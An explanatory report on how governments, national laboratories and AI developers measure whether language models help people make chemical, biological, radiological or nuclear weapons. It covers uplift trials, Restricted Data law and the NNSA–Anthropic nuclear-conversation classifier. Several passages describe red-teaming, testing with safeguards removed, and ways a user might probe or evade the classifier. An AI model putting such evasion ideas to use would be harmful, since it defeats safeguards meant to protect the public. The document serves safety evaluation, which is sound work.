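# How governments and national laboratories work with AI developers on biological, chemical and nuclear misuse

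## Weapons uplift, the agencies involved, and why neither side can test alone

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large language models: software that learns from enormous quantities of text and then answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Some of that text is science, and some of the science bears on weapons. Developers and governments therefore test whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a family that the field shortens to CBRN. (A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.)

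In the United States, software companies do this testing with a centre in the Commerce Department and with the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which also do nuclear weapons work. The United Kingdom has its own AI Security Institute. Most of these arrangements date from 2024 or later. The two sides work together because developers hold the models and governments hold much of the secret knowledge needed to judge how dangerous a model's answers are. How useful this cooperation is depends on the weapon and on what the tester is trying to measure.

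### What uplift measures

Uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task, compared with other resources such as the internet. Attempting a task once may affect how a person does the second time, so testers usually compare groups. They recruit people of similar background, assign them at random, and give one group the model and the other a search engine. If 30% of people finish the task with the model and 20% finish without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. Without the second group, testers would have credited the model with every success in the first.

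Organisations use "uplift" more loosely than that, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists their differing definitions. RAND, a US research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The British institute means help to bad actors with real harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but when it does, it has meant the change from one model version to the next. Readers who see "low uplift" in a company's report therefore need to check what comparison the company made.

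Uplift is also different from what a model knows. Testers measure knowledge with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that the model answers with no human taking part. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks are no longer very informative, although a harder group still distinguishes between models. Even a new benchmark would not measure uplift, because a model can score very well and still give none if its users could have found the same answers by searching or cannot act on them.

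*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) showed how much knowledge and uplift can differ. The team, from Amazon and the private firm Nemesys Insights, had 527 people with little relevant training write attack plans as a fictional attacker. Some used a search engine and some used an unreleased model. Others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day, so the team could measure help with improving a plan separately from help with writing one. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI help. For both new and revised plans, the team called uplift "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale.

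| Type of weapon | Share of cases in which experts rated the model's instruction expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear (acquiring and smuggling material) | 26% | No |

The model gave expert-level instruction about equally often on chemical and radiological weapons. But only the radiological plans were materially better than those of people with a search engine, and they exceeded the threshold only slightly. The scores are also uncertain, because nobody carried out a plan and the experts disagreed about what would have happened if someone had. For the AI-assisted biological plans, scientists put the average chance of delivering the agent at 7%, while reviewers with backgrounds in terrorism research, intelligence, policing or the military put it at 25%.

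Uplift does not measure the chance of an attack, since it concerns people who have already decided to try. Gupta and colleagues drew on a database of past incidents that holds 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. Of these, 214 ended in actual use and 11 caused a hundred or more casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 ended in use and none caused a hundred casualties. A model that doubled a novice's odds of success would matter much more if thousands of people were trying than if two were. Trials cannot show how many people are trying, so any estimate would have to come from intelligence and police work.

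### How the test changes with the weapon

Much of the relevant knowledge in biology is already in print, and the starting materials exist in nature and multiply. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, Los Alamos, 2025) argues that untrained people are often stopped by a lack of the practical skill that biologists pick up over years at the bench, rather than by a lack of knowledge. The paper uses the term "real uplift" for a gain in what a person can do in a laboratory, as opposed to how well the person can describe doing it.

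Two of the trials that Gupta and colleagues tabulate give reason to distrust written tests as a guide to what people can do in a laboratory. In one, researchers gave 57 novices AI help with computer-based biology tasks and measured a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. In the other, researchers had 153 novices work in a laboratory, some of them with models from mid-2025, and found no significant gain on the main measure and only modest help with intermediate steps. The tasks differed, and current models are stronger than those in either trial, so the results don't establish how much AI helps a beginner today. A good biological test requires a laboratory, supervisors and a harmless procedure to stand in for a dangerous one, but little secret information.

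With chemical weapons, the difficulty moves towards ingredients and production. An attacker has to get precursors (the chemicals that react to form the toxic agent), make the agent in small amounts and then in quantity, and load it into something that will spread it. The plot figures above may mean that obtaining some toxic chemical is the easier part, since more than half of the plotters used one, and that nearly everyone fails at quantity and dispersal. In the Amazon study, the model did not improve the science in people's chemical plans. It came closer to the threshold on operational matters, such as evading the police, when people used it to polish plans they had already written. A tester who asked the model only about reactions would have missed this, so a chemical test needs both chemists and people who understand how plots succeed or are discovered.

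A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both scarce and guarded. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), from the industry body of the leading AI developers, reports on 2025 workshops with nuclear security experts and identifies access to material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck. The experts warned at the outset that progress would be hard without classified information, so the forum narrowed its subject to the theft of material and the sabotage of civilian plants. Amazon's nuclear scenario was similar in scope, since participants planned how to acquire and smuggle material but did not have to design a bomb.

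Focusing on material makes sense if material is the bottleneck. However, it leaves out a government, or a group with a government's help, that has the material but lacks a working design. Private testers cannot grade a model's answers about design.

### Restricted Data

They cannot because of a category in US law called Restricted Data. Congress created it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which continued the strict controls of the wartime atomic bomb project, according to *Security Classification of Information*. The current rule, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations, covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (the kind that can fuel a weapon), and on using that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or formally removed from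 the category.

Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official decides that they should. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this "born secret" doctrine applies even to a private researcher or student who works the information out alone. In 1979, a court provisionally blocked a magazine article that its author had assembled from public sources.

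The regulation is somewhat narrower than the slogan suggests. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the Energy Department's Director of Classification decides otherwise. But when private persons generate information without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing whether it is Restricted Data, and neither may delegate the decision. Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, identified at least two uses of this power, both involving isotope separation technology. It is unclear how these provisions apply to a chatbot's output.

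To test whether its model can explain a bomb design, a developer needs the correct answers to mark the model's against, and it cannot lawfully hold those without security clearances and government authorisation. If the model does answer correctly, the transcript may itself be Restricted Data on a commercial server, and the engineers who read it cannot tell whether it is.

Asking someone who does know does not solve the problem. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013), people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm the technical accuracy of classified information that has reached the public domain. The Department of Energy kept the policy when it rewrote its rules in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The same reasoning applies to a transcript. A weapons physicist who tells an engineer that part of it is right has disclosed something, and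 a sufficiently detailed score sheet would also disclose something.

Zhang and Henderson go further and suggest that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, might be born secret if the public could retrieve nuclear weapons information from them. This is a legal argument, not a ruling. If accepted, it would most affect developers who publish their weights, because they cannot filter the model's output after release.

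Biology and chemistry have no counterpart to Restricted Data. Governments hold classified assessments of biological and chemical threats, but a company can hire PhD scientists to grade most answers, as Amazon and Nemesys Insights did.

### What each side brings

Developers have the models, including versions that the public never sees. An official can open a released chatbot, but its refusals and filters will hide much of what it can do. To test it properly, the official needs a reduced-safeguard model, in which the developer has weakened or removed those protections. Developers also employ the engineers who know how to get the most out of the system, and they hold the records of what users ask.

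Governments have classified information, staff cleared to read it, secure rooms in which to discuss it, and threat intelligence. Neither governments nor AI developers can simply share what they have with the other. When Anthropic and US nuclear officials built a filter for nuclear weapons questions, the officials had to keep information classified and the company had to protect its users' data.

Threat intelligence affects which tests to run as well as how to score them. An opinion piece in TIME argues that AI companies concentrate on a lone attacker with a virus and neglect other possibilities. Amazon's chemical, biological and radiological scenarios all involved a lone attacker with $7,500 to spend. An agency that follows real plots could tell a company whether a lone attacker is the right threat to test for.

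Five US bodies recur in the cases. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, supplies people who are allowed to know the answers and to question a model about them. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA official Wendin Smith described the agency's expertise as "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". The weapons laboratories add scientists and places to run experiments. When Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study with OpenAI, it also cited the Energy Department's data and high-performance computing, and a group the laboratory had set up to study AI risks.

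The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the Commerce Department's AI testing body and the industry's main point of contact in government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models before release under agreements with developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from several agencies give feedback on the national security tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks, brings classified knowledge of hacking. The Department of Homeland Security works to prevent and prepare for attacks inside the country, and can contribute its understanding of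 how plots unfold and which ones responders could handle.

The claim that neither side can test alone is strongest for nuclear weapon design and much weaker elsewhere. After the radiological result, Amazon retrained its model and updated its content filter, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model then passed a repeat of the test. Amazon and a private firm did all of this, but that also means the only published account of the repair comes from the people who made it.

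Government and contractor roles also overlap, since a contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos National Laboratory for the NNSA. Some apparent government contributions may be ones that any contractor with the right clearances could make. The question in each case is what government involvement added that a company, or a private contractor working for it, could not have supplied.

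## Los Alamos and OpenAI: measuring AI help in a working biology laboratory

A good biological test needs little classified information, so a national laboratory has to contribute other resources, such as benches, instruments and people who know how to run an experiment. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced that they would combine these resources with OpenAI's models. The laboratory published a pilot study with ten participants in December 2025. By then, a private non-profit had finished a 153-person trial of much the same question.

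### The plan and the experiment

OpenAI's earlier tests had asked people to write about biological threats, and its researchers had found that GPT-4 gave participants a mild advantage. OpenAI (2024) and Los Alamos then jointly announced an experiment in which people would do laboratory work with help from GPT-4o. The model could take in speech and images, so a user could point a camera at the equipment and ask for help. The announcement linked the work to President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, which had asked the Energy Department's laboratories to help evaluate advanced models.

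In their published plans, Los Alamos National Laboratory said it would test experts, while OpenAI said both experts and novices would take part. The Axios article *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* described a first experiment in which someone unskilled in molecular biology would get *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin. The laboratory eventually ran the novice experiment, and no experts took part.

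Romero-Severson and colleagues also gave up on voice and vision features after finding in preliminary runs that these distracted volunteers, who went back to reading text. The model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. For the study itself, the team switched to o1, a text-based model that works through a problem before answering, and encouraged participants to use its "deep research" mode. This seemed to fix the problem of invented buttons, although participants complained that the long answers slowed them down.

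Ten laboratory employees volunteered. None had worked in a wet lab, where people handle liquids and living material. The team randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and five to use only the internet. Everyone had to insert a harmless piece of DNA into *E. coli*, grow the bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The work took three days, and participants had to complete each day's work before starting the next. Laboratory staff then checked for proinsulin by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. Participants worked separately, under observation, and had two attempts.

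On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with o1 and three without had done so. The paper emphasises these figures when reporting its results, but its methods define success as finding the product, proinsulin. Mass spectrometry confirmed proinsulin for only three people with o1 and two without.

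A difference of one person between groups of five is very weak evidence. If o1 had made no difference, its users would still have led by at least that much half the time by chance. The first-attempt result, three successes against one, would have come about by chance roughly one time in four. With one success in the internet group, all five o1 users would have had to succeed for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

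Romero-Severson and colleagues call the work a pilot, say it was too small for statistically significant results, and describe the outcome as "consistent with" uplift. They also admit that the task was too easy, since people without AI could mostly complete it. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which made the task easier still and may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

The team's advice on designing the next study is more useful than the pilot's result. They say the task must be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong. It should also be hard enough that almost nobody can do it without AI, and it should resemble something a particular kind of attacker would need to do. The team would score the task by measurement rather than by an observer's opinion, and divide it into segments that everyone attempts, even those who failed the previous one. The pilot was not divided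 this way, so a person who failed on the second day provided no information about the third.

It is not only the task that they would change, however.

They also argue that uplift studies should stop pursuing statistical significance, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. Instead, they say, studies should record in detail how participants use the model and where they go wrong. They offer a rule of thumb that bases the number of participants on an attacker's persistence. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI group should have about 100 people, enough to notice a success that happens about once in a hundred tries. But a group of 100 would miss such a success more than a third of the time. Detailed records can show how a model helps or misleads someone, but a developer or official deciding on safeguards also needs a numerical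 estimate of how much it helps.

Five months before the paper, the laboratory described the work to the public with more confidence. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2 July 2025) reports that AI guided non-experts in engineering bacteria to "produce and purify insulin", and that the findings show ways in which AI can uplift novices. It does not give the number of participants or mention the internet-only group. According to the paper, the product was proinsulin, the participants did not purify it, and uplift is a possibility that a larger study would have to confirm.

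OpenAI supplied the models, explained how they worked and gave technical advice. Los Alamos supplied the participants, the experts, the laboratory, the instruments and the ethical review, and paid for the study from its internal research budget. Nothing in the published design depended on classified information. (OpenAI's models have also run on Los Alamos computers, which is a separate project.)

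### The trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran its trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 people could use AI models and the internet, while 76 could use only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

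Together, the five tasks modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Nobody helped them when they got stuck. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block some conversations.

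The team took several precautions that the pilot lacked. It announced its main measure in advance, so that it could not pick the best-looking result afterwards. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Everyone received four hours of AI training before the random assignment, and the team blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices. It also counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, because leaving them out could have made the groups unequal.

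The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
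| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where the AI group's lead narrowly missed statistical significance and its members succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the lead was significant, 80% to 63%. That comparison is less reliable because AI access may have affected who kept coming.

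Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit a modest benefit best, but they are also consistent with no benefit, a slight hindrance or a doubling of the chance of success. The team then divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead on 21 of them. Those 21 leads are not independent evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, but they do suggest that the models helped people to get started.

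### How large a trial has to be

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if that effect exists. It depends on how many people take part and how many succeed. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, so the trial lost most of its power to detect a smaller difference.

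If AI really doubled a novice's chance of success, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the AI group would have about ten successes on average. But with five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant difference. Under the team's test, a trial of this size has about a 29% chance of detecting a true doubling. Hong and colleagues put the figure at 36% for a doubling of the odds, which is nearly the same thing at such low rates. A less cautious test raises the chance to almost 40%, but on any of these figures the trial would probably have missed a doubling.

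A trial would need roughly 250 to 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one. A co-author of the original trial put its cost at $1.9 million in a post published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. The larger trial would cost between $6 million and $8 million if cost rose in line with the number of participants, but it would probably cost less because most of the expense is fixed.

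Researchers can also make a trial more informative without adding participants by choosing a different task. If half the internet group could complete the task, a trial of this size would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting a rise to 70% in the AI group. The Los Alamos team instead recommends a task that almost nobody completes without AI. Had nobody in the internet group succeeded, five successes in the AI group would have been enough to detect a difference. But this approach works only if AI enables a fair number of novices to do something that is practically impossible without it. If the success rate without AI is a few per cent, a doubling would matter to anyone worried about weapons but would be very hard to detect.

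The models may therefore have given some help, even though the trial found no significant difference. The trial is much better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted beforehand that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If that had been the true rate, a result as low as four out of 77 would have been practically impossible. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after the trial. That seems reasonable for the models of mid-2025, as long as nobody concludes that they gave no help at all.

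### Why the models didn't help more

About 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, against nine in the internet group, but only four of the 14 had also assembled the DNA, compared with five of the nine. Those who did both had completed all three core tasks, because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus.

Participants began the DNA assembly task at a computer, where they had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before doing any work by hand. In the original analysis, the AI group appeared to succeed at this stage, because 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA, which seemed to show that the rest lacked practical skill.

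Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, came to a different conclusion in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, whereas 12 out of 56 would have been 21%.

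The 41% is an upper estimate of how many novices could have done the practical work with good advice, because those who planned correctly may have been more capable, and nobody knows how the others would have done with the right plan. The counts cover only the AI group, so they cannot show whether people with the internet alone planned any better. Even so, the analysis weakens the argument that practical skill stopped most of these novices, because many of them failed before practical skill could matter, and the models had often given them wrong advice.

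A novice is poorly equipped to notice such mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times for its article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". The AI group's confidence in the models' usefulness fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

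Participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. However, Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells, and people who uploaded more images did no better. More practice with AI might have helped, but the trial provides little direct evidence that it would.

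### Better results at a computer

People using models of the same generation did far better on tasks done entirely on a computer ("in silico"). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered most of the questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long exercise each.

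With AI, the novices' accuracy rose a little more than threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds. The AI users did better on seven of the eight sets. The team had scores from experts working without AI on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. Nearly 90% of the AI users showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

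The exception was a long virology exercise in which everyone received the key scientific paper. People with AI scored 53% and people without it 58%, a difference too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper meant people had to read rather than search for information. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from AI finding and explaining published information. But this one result is weak evidence, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

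Differences in the tasks explain the two studies' very different results better than the age of the models does, since both studies used systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. In most of the computer study, participants could succeed by passing on a correct answer, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the laboratory, participants had to carry out even correct advice by hand, and one wrong answer could ruin weeks of work. The laboratory trial's main measure also required success at three difficult tasks, so it could miss a small advantage on one of them.

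Even at the computer, people did not make full use of what the models could do. On a test of molecular biology methods, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model working alone scored 49%. The largest gain in the study came on a coding exercise about DNA fragments, where people with AI scored 78% and people without it scored 17%. The participants in that exercise could program, but most people in the laboratory trial had to get similar help through ordinary conversation, which may partly explain why they so often ended up with the wrong DNA.

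### Newer models

Every model in these three studies is older than the ones now in use. Los Alamos tested a model from 2024, and the other two studies relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the trial's participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. SecureBio has also tested a pre-release model that outscored every expert on the virology troubleshooting questions used in the comparison. Better advice should remove one cause of failure, but we can't tell from the advice alone how many more novices would succeed in the laboratory.

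There appears to be no published wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models. OpenAI has worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on an experiment in which GPT-5 improved a laboratory procedure over several rounds. That work tests how well a model can refine an experiment and does not show whether a beginner could carry one out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already added safeguards in 2025 because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to make biological weapons.

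Developers release new models faster than trials can be completed. Four new leading models came out during Active Site's trial, and a team of four had spent more than a year on the project. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly recommend using a few large studies to find out exactly where AI helps people, then building tests of those points that are cheap for developers to repeat.

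### Whether the work needed a national laboratory

Testing novices on a harmless task did not require a national laboratory. Active Site recruited 15 times as many participants as Los Alamos, used a more rigorous design and obtained models with their classifiers switched off. It had its own ethical review, and an advisory board that included national security experts considered whether publication was safe. The METR post argues that the main obstacle to more such trials is a shortage of people who can organise them, not money. Los Alamos has the staff and laboratories to run one, but so do many universities and companies.

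One advantage of government involvement is independence from the industry. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum helped to pay for Active Site's trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design. Los Alamos paid for its own study and needed OpenAI only for the models and technical advice. But public money did not make the Los Alamos result more reliable. Active Site registered its trial in advance and used blind assessment, which protected better against bias, and it stated plainly in its public summary that the main measure had shown no significant benefit.

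A stronger reason to involve the national laboratories is to test whether AI helps experts. Los Alamos already employs trained scientists, who are harder to recruit than students. In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced that they would test whether AI helps such scientists with laboratory work, but neither the pilot nor the larger trial did so. AI might help experts more than novices, because experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Experts also start much closer to being able to do harm.

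The laboratory could also choose more realistic tasks. Its own team argues that a study's design should follow from a specific account of the attacker, including their skills, resources and aims. A laboratory with access to threat intelligence could base that account on real cases and keep the details secret. It could also oversee work on hazardous questions that a private group could not safely study or publish. The project with OpenAI used none of these advantages, so it offers no evidence of how much they would add.

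## The NNSA and Anthropic: a filter for nuclear weapons questions

Unlike the Los Alamos pilot, Anthropic's work with the NNSA depended on classified information from the start, because it concerned nuclear weapons. The work began in April 2024 and led to a classifier, announced in August 2025, that sorts nuclear conversations with Anthropic's model Claude into concerning and benign. The NNSA put some of its secret judgement into a form that a private company could use, which no private tester could have done. It is much less certain how well the classifier works, because the only published figures come from a small test on invented conversations.

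### Testing Claude in a top secret environment

NNSA staff first red teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, attacking the model to find weaknesses that someone could exploit to develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic told Axios it believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment. The company prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business. The NNSA then moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025.

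A secure environment keeps transcripts that may contain Restricted Data off commercial servers. An NNSA physicist can ask Claude a classified question and judge the answer entirely within a system approved for classified information.

Anthropic did not disclose what the tests found, although it told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public doesn't know whether Claude gave the NNSA any worrying answers or, if it did, whether they went beyond what a person could find by searching. This makes it harder to judge the main criticism of the project, which concerns what nuclear information Claude could provide in the first place.

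### A list that the company could use

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard. The NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's staff work with it.

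This was possible because a filter can flag worrying questions without containing the answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that an amateur would have to solve ten design problems to build a working device, and that public textbooks discuss only three of them. A weapons scientist could tell a company's engineers what all ten problems are without explaining how to solve any, and the engineers could then build software that recognises questions about them.

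A list like this also reveals less than a score sheet would, because an official can call a subject sensitive without confirming that any particular answer is right.

Anyone who read the list would still learn which subjects the NNSA thinks worth guarding, and that might point a weapons programme towards a problem it had overlooked. Officials presumably had to leave out or blur any indicator that would reveal too much, and the classifier may be weakest on the subjects those indicators cover. Nobody outside the project can tell how much they held back.

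A user might also try to reconstruct the list by asking thousands of questions and noting which ones the filter blocked. That would be much harder if the filter only flagged conversations for review, because the user would not see which ones it flagged. Anthropic describes its classifier as a monitoring tool and does not say that a flag blocks Claude's answer.

A private contractor with cleared physicists could perhaps have written a similar list, but only the government can decide that a list based on classified knowledge is safe to give to an AI company. Anthropic chose to use the list, which is relevant to whether such help could amount to censorship, a question discussed in a later section.

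### Building and checking the classifier

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, which the company compares to an email spam filter. Real conversations would have been the best test material, but the company had to protect its users' data. The NNSA therefore supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 others, according to a spokesperson in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

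Each invented prompt had an expected label, concerning or benign. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on their comments and repeated the process.

These checks gave the NNSA a second way to share its judgement without revealing secrets. A specialist may draw on classified knowledge when objecting that a harmless-looking prompt is worrying, but Anthropic receives only a corrected label. Anthropic has not said how often the agency disagreed with it, which would help to show how much the agency's staff added at this stage beyond what they had already put into the list.

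A better way to measure what the NNSA's secret list contributed would be to build a second classifier from textbooks and other public sources, then test both on new prompts labelled by the NNSA. If the two did about equally well, the secret list would have added little. Uplift trials similarly include a group without AI to measure how much AI helps. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published such a comparison for the classifier, so the benefit of the government's contribution is plausible but unmeasured.

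The test is also limited because it only measures how well the classifier reproduces the NNSA's judgement of conversations that Anthropic made up. A real attacker might split a question into innocent-looking parts, disguise it as coursework or write in another language. Anthropic says that the invented prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and that real traffic turned out to be more complex.

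### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, hence the "96% accuracy" in the headlines. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported that the classifier had mislabelled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful, then corrected this to say that it had missed 5.2% of the harmful ones.

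The published percentages also show roughly what share of the test prompts were concerning. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so a 5.2% error rate among concerning prompts can produce a 3.8% error rate overall only if about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If the test used about 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 were benign.

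Harmful conversations make up a much smaller share of real traffic than of Anthropic's test. Students, journalists and worried citizens ask about nuclear subjects, and very few of them want to build a weapon. Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of conversations, so the 96% figure does not carry over to real traffic. A filter that flagged everything would have been 73% accurate on the test, and one that flagged nothing would be almost 100% accurate on real traffic, though both would be useless. The detection rate and the false-positive rate are more informative, because neither depends directly on how many conversations of each kind there are.

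The filter missed 11 or 12 of the 220 prompts it should have flagged, so its true detection rate for prompts like these is probably between about 91% and 97%.

The filter flagged none of the 80 benign prompts, but this shows only that its false-positive rate is below about 4%, with the usual 95% confidence. If a filter wrongly flags a share *p* of benign conversations, its chance of making no mistakes on *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops below one in twenty when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*, which is nearly 4% for 80 prompts.

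A perfect score would also be unsurprising from a filter with a lower but still troublesome error rate. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would classify 80 of them correctly about 45% of the time. Eighty prompts are therefore far too few to support Anthropic's suggestion that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning".

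Even the 4% limit holds only if the synthetic test prompts resemble what people really ask, and if Anthropic had not already tuned the classifier on them. Axios reports that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. If it used some of the same prompts for both, the classifier would probably do worse on new ones. Anthropic called the testing preliminary, and its published account does not make clear whether the two sets of prompts overlapped.

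### A hypothetical million conversations

A small false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when concerning conversations are rare. Suppose that people hold one million nuclear-related conversations with a model, that 100 of these are concerning, and that the filter detects 95% of the concerning ones. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published the real ones. The filter will correctly flag 95 conversations. The number of false alarms depends on its false-positive rate across the other 999,900.

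| Share of benign conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of all flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% (roughly the limit from 80 prompts) | about 37,500 | 95 | 0.25% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, more than 99 of every 100 flags would be wrong. The rate would have to fall to 0.01%, or one benign conversation in 10,000, for about half the flags to be right. Anthropic's test results are consistent with every row of the table. To rule out a rate above 1%, the company would need to test about 300 benign prompts with no false positives, which is easily feasible. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000.

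How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. If the filter blocked the answer, at the 1% rate it would turn away 10,000 people with legitimate questions. If an employee spent five minutes reading each flagged conversation, the false alarms would take more than 800 hours, and a stranger would have read the chats of 10,000 innocent people. If a flag only triggered another automated check, false alarms would matter much less.

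Detecting every harmful conversation would raise the number of correct flags in the table only from 95 to 100, and it would not reduce the false alarms. Most of the practical gain for a filter of this kind has to come from flagging fewer benign conversations, and Anthropic's test had fewer benign prompts than any other kind.

### What happened on live traffic

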